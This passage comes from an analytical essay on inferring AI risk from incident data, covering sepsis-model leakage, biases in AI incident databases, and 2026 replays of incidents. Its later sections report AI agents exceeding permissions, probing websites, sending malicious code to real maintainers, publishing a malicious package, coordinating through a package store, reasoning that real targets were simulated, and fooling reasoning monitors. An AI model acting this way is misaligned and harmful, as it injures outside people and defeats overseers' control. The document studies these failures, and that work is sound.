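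Although the study was retrospective, the researchers could find the leak because the hospital's records included the time of every score and order. With only each patient's highest score and a list of treatments, they could have calculated the 0.87 but neither of the lower figures. Agent logs are usually timestamped too, but they may not record when a person first became suspicious.

### Less data or leaked suspicion?

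Earlier scores also use less information, and most models perform worse when they have less information. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues ran two checks to see whether this difference explained the drop in performance.

First, they divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders each had at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. The gap was smaller for patients with more data, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the drop. The check is imperfect because each patient's record kept growing between the two cut-offs.

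Second, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, a drop of 0.09. The Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, a drop of 0.15. If the simple model's drop shows how much accuracy is lost by predicting earlier, then about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop came from its dependence on orders. This estimate is crude because the two models differ in other ways. Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop to both earlier prediction and dependence on orders. The simple model's 0.51 also suggests that predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it is very hard, even for a model that doesn't use their orders.

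The larger drop, from 0.87 to 0.62, may also have another cause. Patients with sepsis stayed in the hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others, so with complete records they had more chances to reach a high score. But they met the criteria for sepsis after a median of only 5 hours. Once the researchers discarded scores from after that point, the patients without sepsis had more chances. Onset matching, which Do and colleagues used for this problem, would have made the comparison fairer.

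Even so, the alarm may have helped some patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital when staff could see the Epic warnings. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

### What changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first version. Epic also replaced the old formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, according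 to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method. They list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely causes of the first version's poor performance. But Dutta and colleagues list medication given to patients among the new version's inputs, so it may still pick up some of what doctors think.

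Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, using scores the software produced in real time after each system switched to it. They first excluded all scores produced after the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then also excluded scores produced after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. To measure predictive value, they set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

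| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors recognized it | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before recognition (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order. Version 1 also ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC before sepsis was 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 is therefore better, and it can identify many at-risk patients before their doctors act.

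However, these figures aren't directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47, because their study covered patients admitted to the hospital, while the new one included emergency patients who went home. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. Such patients can inflate the AUROC, and probably did in Do and colleagues' unmatched comparison. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

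As Wong and colleagues applied the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient could count as having sepsis only after receiving both a culture and antibiotics. Their study therefore can't show whether the alarm catches cases that doctors would never have treated, where a warning could matter most. An alarm could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, and so help create the outcome it predicts. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to version 2, though all four systems had already been using version 1's alarms.

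Dutta and colleagues avoided that effect by hiding the scores from doctors. They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' check and found no drop in AUROC for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so the earlier cut-off probably removed few scores, which makes the result less reassuring. AUROC dropped slightly under a Medicare definition that dates onset from symptoms and organ damage.

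For lactate, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop could be a sign of leakage, but the two AUROCs may not be comparable. A related measure that depends on how many alarms are correct rose. This suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients left in the comparison.

### Why most alarms are still false

Version 2 distinguishes fairly well between patients with and without sepsis before doctors recognize it, but most of its alarms are still false. At Michigan, 10,000 visits would include about 410 with sepsis. An alarm set to catch 60% of them would correctly flag about 250, but it would also flag about 1,600 patients who never develop sepsis.

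MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four systems, but Oregon had a higher predictive value because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but EHRIntelligence describes a study of version 1 in which higher thresholds missed more patients and delayed detection.

Counting patients also understates the burden on staff, because the software scores each patient every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

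*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the general version of the model without local training. Counting each stay once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alarms for every correct one. For patients with sepsis, this method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms.

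They then checked each hourly score against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately with a 12-hour window, the AUROC dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.85, perhaps partly because their hospitals had trained the model locally.

Hospitals often silence further alarms for a patient after the first to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who eventually developed sepsis had often set off false alarms earlier, and the silence probably blocked later alarms that would have been correct.

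## Public incident databases

Hospital records like those in the Epic study give the time of each order and include patients who never developed sepsis. Public databases of AI incidents rarely have either advantage. They collect news reports of harm, so they contain very few examples without harm, and much of the information about each case became available only after the harm.

### Who reports incidents

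The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020. Its editors accept any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of near harm. Anyone can submit an article through a web form for editors to review, but a small group supplies most of the submissions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The database then held 1,460 incidents. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read and don't search systematically.

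The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on public submissions and human editors. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that uses news articles instead of submissions. Software groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It is much larger than the databases that rely on submissions, probably in part because it counts some events more than once. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up article that appears weeks later can be recorded as a separate incident.

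### Fields that depend on the outcome

Several of the fields that look useful for prediction, such as severity, can be filled in only after the harm has occurred. Sometimes the severity is unclear even then. When Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, they assumed the worst case if the reports left the outcome unclear. In one incident, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it on the assumption that this was the wrong decision.

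Researchers usually have to infer an incident's cause from news reports about it, which seldom contain enough technical detail. Company responses are even scarcer. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging them in 2023, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then.

The number of press reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58. Journalists write more about serious harm, so this number would probably be very useful to a model trained to pick out the worst incidents. It can't help predict incidents, though, because it is always zero before the harm occurs.

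Other fields describe facts from before the incident, such as who developed the system and who deployed it. These could be legitimate predictors, even though someone entered them later. How much the system could do without human approval is a promising candidate, but most incident classification schemes have no field for it, as Srivastava and Sah (2026) point out in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*.

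Even a good predictor is hard to use without a reliable date for the harm. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the date each harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident. Among incidents with both dates, the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases.

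### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database, and they give illustrative examples of harms that are filtered out.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | A student gradually stops being able to write without a chatbot |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI was involved | A bank rejects an applicant, who never learns that a model set the score |
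| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes a conversation in which a chatbot gave dangerous advice |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company finds the problem in its own logs and keeps it confidential |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Many small effects add up to a serious harm without any single event |

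Slow, cumulative harms can be missed at almost every stage of getting into an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. By contrast, one shocking answer from an American chatbot may go viral the same day.

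Small differences at each filter multiply. If 90% of one kind of harm passes each filter, 53% of it reaches the database (0.9 to the sixth power). If 50% of another kind passes each filter, only 1.6% does. The first kind would appear 34 times as often as the second even if both were equally common. (These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

### Why the share of incidents with a feature isn't a risk

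Even a database that recorded every harm would have the weakness of a case series. It would give the share of harms that had some feature, while someone deciding whether to allow that feature needs the chance of harm when it is present. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(harm | feature) = P(feature | harm) × P(harm) / P(feature)

The database provides only the first term on the right. The other two are the frequencies of harm and of the feature among all uses.

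Suppose a database contains 200 incidents in which an agent destroyed data, and in 120 of them (60%) the agent had administrator access. Suppose also that an agent destroys data in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The risk then depends on how many ordinary runs have administrator access. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

| Share of all runs with administrator access | Harmful runs per 10,000 with access | Harmful runs per 10,000 without access |
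|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 4 |

All three rows are compatible with the same 200 incidents. Administrator access is a strong warning sign in the first row, uninformative in the second, and a sign of safety in the third.

The reporting filters also distort the first term. If incidents with administrator access are three times as likely as others to reach the database, perhaps because they make better news stories, then only a third of all such harms involved that access, not 60%.

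### Rising counts

The number of recorded incidents rises with how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the database.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure use and risk separately in conversations where Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk was that the chatbot would encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them. They found 2 matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One of the 2025 entries drew on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another covered chatbot personas on several platforms. Because of those two entries, the estimated number of harms in the database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. In the OECD monitor, excluding duplicates and general articles, the number rose from 1 to 4 over the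 same period.

They then estimated the totals from OpenAI's published figures and data on web traffic.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

By a rough estimate, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimated fall in risk is based entirely on OpenAI's own tests of how its models respond, whose results the researchers applied to all chatbots. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the usage estimates, their model gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use fell. Neither incident database could have shown this, because both record only harm.

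The same problem affects forecasts. One forecast, fitted to yearly totals from the AIID, projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. When tested on 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data, its method didn't always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The forecast was published well before 2030, so nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome.

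Even if the forecast comes true, we still won't know whether AI has become more dangerous. If use grew tenfold and harm per use fell by a third, recorded incidents would rise 6.7-fold. If use only doubled but harm per use quadrupled, they would rise eightfold. Both increases are within the forecast range. The database itself also changes. The model includes a break in the trend around 2021, just after the AIID opened, and a single person compiled about half of the reports. The forecast may still be useful for planning how many editors the database will need.

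### Whether any warning sign came first

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and the AIID (47). Two researchers read each incident and chose one main failure. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to the way people or organizations deployed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to technical failures of the model and 59 (4%) to mishandled data. Sexualized depictions and sexual exploitation of children accounted for a third of the incidents.

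Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models can't by itself anticipate the most often documented harms to children. This is plausible, but they recorded neither test scores nor which company made each system, so their data can't be used to check whether models with better scores had fewer incidents. The small share of technical failures may also reflect what journalists can see from outside a company.

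None of the proposed warning signs in this dataset is dated before the harm. Some of the failures, such as designing a chatbot to seem like a friend, must have existed beforehand, but the researchers coded them from reports of the harm and have no count of similar chatbots that hurt no one. Their agreement on the main failure was modest (0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they treat those findings as provisional.

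*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) has better information about timing. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents, disclosed between February and September 2026, in which AI agents broke rules or exceeded their permissions. They required a primary source for each, such as a developer's report or an independent investigation. Often, an agent found the permitted route to its goal blocked and tried another. In three cases, agents that couldn't download public data in the normal way began probing the providers' websites for weaknesses.

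The logs often make the order of events clear, and the blocked route did come first. But Lemieux and Abouzeid selected incidents in which an agent misbehaved and someone disclosed it, so they have no cases of agents that met a blocked route and stopped, which might be the usual outcome.

Only one of the databases' sources gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, with all 19 occurring in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 35. These rates apply only to tests with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off.

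The largest incident also had an early sign. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff had noticed problematic behavior in late May, but the company didn't respond adequately. This sign could count as a warning of the break-in, which came about six weeks later, but at best as detection of the agents' unauthorized internet access, which had begun on May 26. We don't know how often staff see similar behavior that doesn't lead to an incident, so this case can't show how many false alarms such a sign would cause.

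Allmendinger and colleagues examined companies' risk disclosures, a possible warning sign with a definite date. Publicly traded American companies must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The researchers matched incidents to 18,229 filings from 328 companies, using 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the incident.

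| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 45% of cases. The figure was 62% for system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

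A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. After shuffling, the match rate for system failures was still 54%, so most of the actual 62% reflects how many risks companies list. For harms to society, the shuffled rate was 29%, far above the actual 1%, so companies do leave those risks out.

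There is little sign of reverse causation here. Of the 972 times that a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies began to mention AI risks at about the same time. However, using the databases' listed dates throughout made another 106 incidents appear to have a prior disclosure, because companies had made those filings after the harm began but before the listed dates.

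Even with the right dates, the 45% is only a sensitivity. The study started from incidents and didn't test whether companies that disclose a risk are more likely to have an incident later. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% of the companies disclosed some kind of AI harm, so disclosure may be of little use for predicting which of them will have an incident.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to count uses as well as harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend questions of the form "Among [these people or systems] that [do this], how many [harms] per [year]?", which require the analyst to specify a denominator. The total number of uses is enough to turn a count of harms into a rate, but to evaluate a warning sign, the analyst also needs to know how many uses had the sign, as in the administrator example.

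The denominators needed to turn incident counts into rates are often unavailable. If experts' estimates of a denominator differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no answer. They couldn't classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Even with a denominator, the incident count would still omit harms that were never recorded in the database.

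To account for missing harms, Srivastava and Sah suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which are calculated under the most extreme assumptions about unreported cases. If a share p of recorded incidents has a feature and a fraction ρ of all incidents goes unreported, the true share lies between (1 − ρ)p, if none of the unreported incidents has the feature, and (1 − ρ)p + ρ, if all of them do.

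In the administrator example, p is 60%. If half of all incidents go unreported, the true share is between 30% and 80%. If 90% go unreported, it is between 6% and 96%, which is nearly useless. The bounds account for the possible effect of reporting bias, but calculating them still requires a guess at ρ.

The E-value deals with confounding, in which some third factor makes a feature and a harm appear together. Suppose agents with administrator access cause harm three times as often as others, perhaps only because companies give that access for harder jobs. The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

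E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

With a risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. To account for the whole risk ratio, difficult jobs would have to be associated with both administrator access and harm by risk ratios of at least 5.4 each. If that seems implausible, confounding probably doesn't explain all of it.

A warning sign can have a large E-value even if it appears too late to be useful. In the earlier invented example of user protests, whole transcripts with a protest were about 300 times as likely to be harmful as those without one, so protests had an E-value of about 600 despite being useless as a warning. Calculating an E-value also requires a risk ratio, which a database of incidents alone can't provide.

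Near-miss logging would record failures that someone caught in time. The usual model is aviation's confidential reporting system, the ASRS. Srivastava and Sah explain the value of such records by splitting expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. In their invented example, two lenders each use an AI system that makes 1,000 credit decisions a month, 3% of them faulty. At the first lender, the system acts almost entirely on its own and 85% of the faulty decisions go through, which results in 25.5 harmful decisions a month. At the second, people review the larger loans and 15% go through, which results in 4.5. Near-miss logs would show 30 faulty decisions at each lender, but someone who saw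 only the harmful decisions might conclude that the first had a much worse model.

These logs would also give researchers some of the missing comparison cases, namely failures that didn't end in harm. In one of the institute's test runs, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that a good reporting system would count contained cases like this along with the failures. But near-miss logs also leave cases out, because staff can only record what they notice and may not want to report their mistakes. The AIID already accepts near harms, but it mostly records those that reach the press.

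### The case for incident data

Despite these problems, incident databases have an important advantage over laboratory tests. They record harm alleged to have occurred in the real world, so researchers don't have to wonder whether the behavior would appear outside an artificial test. A single well-documented incident is also enough to prove that a failure is possible, even if no one knows how often the system was used.

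Incidents can reveal kinds of harm that model tests aren't designed to find. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents from the AIID, identified six ways in which harm comes about and checked them on a random sample of 200. One of the six is failure of human oversight, and another is "integration harm", in which merely using AI in a particular setting has harmful side effects. Tests of the model alone could easily miss both. Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Incident data alone can't support that conclusion, since simple systems may be involved so often just because there are so many of them.

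Good investigations make incidents much more informative. Richards and colleagues describe an analysis of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones. The analysis was possible because public investigators had published detailed reports, which don't exist for most AI incidents.

Incidents can suggest hypotheses that no test designer had thought of. Before the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used a store of software packages as a message board to exchange techniques and encouragement. Testing one agent at a time could not have uncovered this behavior.

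Another such hypothesis is that agents break rules more often when permitted routes are blocked. This is easy to test. Researchers could give agents matched tasks under the same safeguards, some with a permitted solution and some without, and compare how often the agents break the rules. Where the original setup still exists, researchers could also re-run the incident, changing one condition at a time.

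## Re-running incidents and varying their conditions

An incident happens only once, so researchers can't tell from its log which circumstances mattered. But if they have the full log, they can give the model the same text it had just before it misbehaved and let it continue from there many times. Its behavior will vary between runs because it chooses its words partly at random. The researchers can then change one suspected cause, such as a sentence about who owns a server, and compare how often the misbehavior occurs with and without the change. If they change nothing else and do enough runs to rule out chance, any difference in the rates must be due to the change.

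In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used this method on incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognizing the name of a real company. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the company details were clearly fake, it never stopped. The real name seems to have made some difference, but the model stopped in the original incident mostly by luck, so someone who read only the log might overestimate how reliably it leaves real targets alone.

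### Telling the model that its target was real

In the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The most severe case, according to AISI (2026), was the attempt described earlier to get a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

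Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, telling it that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace the older part of their transcript with a summary, because a model can read only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the internet connection was live, or that attacking the project wouldn't help find the hidden data. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while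 another AI model simulated the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the real internet. The researchers tested each model with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, doing 25 runs at each of the nine levels, or 225 per model. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

The clarifications didn't lower the rate at which Mythos 5 continued. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but that is still far below the rate without the prohibition.

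The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Once it had about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its conduct stayed the same as clarifications were added, so ignorance can't fully explain that conduct, and the answers were useless for predicting it.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked the models. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all versions of Claude, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

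The summary described an attack that was already under way and listed further steps, so the replays measured whether a model would stop an attack, not whether it would start one. The researchers also used the neutral wording in every run, so they couldn't measure how much the word "personas" had contributed to the original incident, though the attack could continue without it.

### A belief that followed the decision

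The replays suggest that the model often claims a target is simulated after it has decided to attack. The claim may therefore be a poor warning sign, even though it is common in the logs of these attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the shift. A language model rated the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in each run as pointing away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in 6 and supporting a link in 1.

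Anthropic found a similar pattern in a different incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The company paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the plan, but in only about 15% of them some 180 actions later.

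Anthropic also showed each result from that incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The claim, like the users' protests in the earlier example, may be largely caused by the attack. An analyst testing it as a predictor would therefore have to count only what the model wrote before it committed to the plan.

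Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check.

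### Orders, reminders and a way out

In its replays of the package incident, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of runs with these signs, compared with about 11% without them. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs.

An unambiguous statement worked better. When the latest output included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This seems to conflict with the AISI replays, in which equally plain statements had no effect. One possible reason is that AISI put its clarifications in a summary, which moved further back in the context with every turn, while Anthropic put its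 statement in the output the model had just received.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied the number of turns between the reminder and the next action. The results show that this number can matter.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
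| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic also tested something close to the hypothesis that agents break rules when permitted routes are blocked. The research model had begun to attack outside systems after the machine it was supposed to break into shut down. In replays, the company told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started at the point where the machine shut down, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model abandoned the task in only 40% of runs. A blocked route may be much less dangerous if the agent has a permitted way to give up, at least early on.

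### Newer models and built scenarios

To learn whether the July incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated security exercises that resembled it. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not carrying out an attack.

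| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
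| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also recognized more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because it mostly gave up when an attack looked difficult. Opus 4.8 usually hit its text limit before its run was over, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real.

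Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attempted delivery in these exercises, but both often continued the attack in the replays of the original incident. Preparation also counted in the replays, which explains some of the difference. The replays also started with an attack in progress, which a model may continue even if it rarely starts one.

### A scenario chosen because it went wrong

These rates don't estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in ordinary use. It continued in 25 of 25 replays that began just before the harmful act, and it attempted delivery in 60% of exercises designed to resemble the incident. In the original test, before anyone had selected the runs that went wrong, it took an unsanctioned action of any kind in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but that rate applies only to the test's unusual conditions.

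The overall rate of harm depends on how often agents get into such a situation as well as on what they do there. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 runs reaches a point like the one in the replays. If the agent always continues from there, the situation adds 1 harmful run per 10,000. If a prohibition cuts the rate of continuing to 12%, the situation adds 0.12 harmful runs per 10,000. The replays provide the 100% and 12% rates, but the frequency of the situation has to come from a count of ordinary runs.

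The choice of scenario can also change how models compare. In an exercise Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models had rates of 1% or less in AISI's exercises. Mythos 5 was the worst in both sets of exercises, but the estimate of how much safer its successors are differs greatly between them.

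Both teams built these exercises after they knew what had gone wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no indication of misbehavior this severe, and none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### Searching the logs for more cases

Researchers can replay only the incidents they find. AISI discovered the July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, as its *Incident Report* explains. AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

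A large review can miss an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents. But an AI agent that helped select the transcripts had overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

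Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

That result is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time by chance (0.5⁴), and the four were alike because they all came from tests built by the same partner. Claude never reviewed the other 98% of the transcripts. The reviewer could also make the same mistake as the model under review. Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these would have missed the package incident because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

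The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million. This rate is not useful because many of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an attack.

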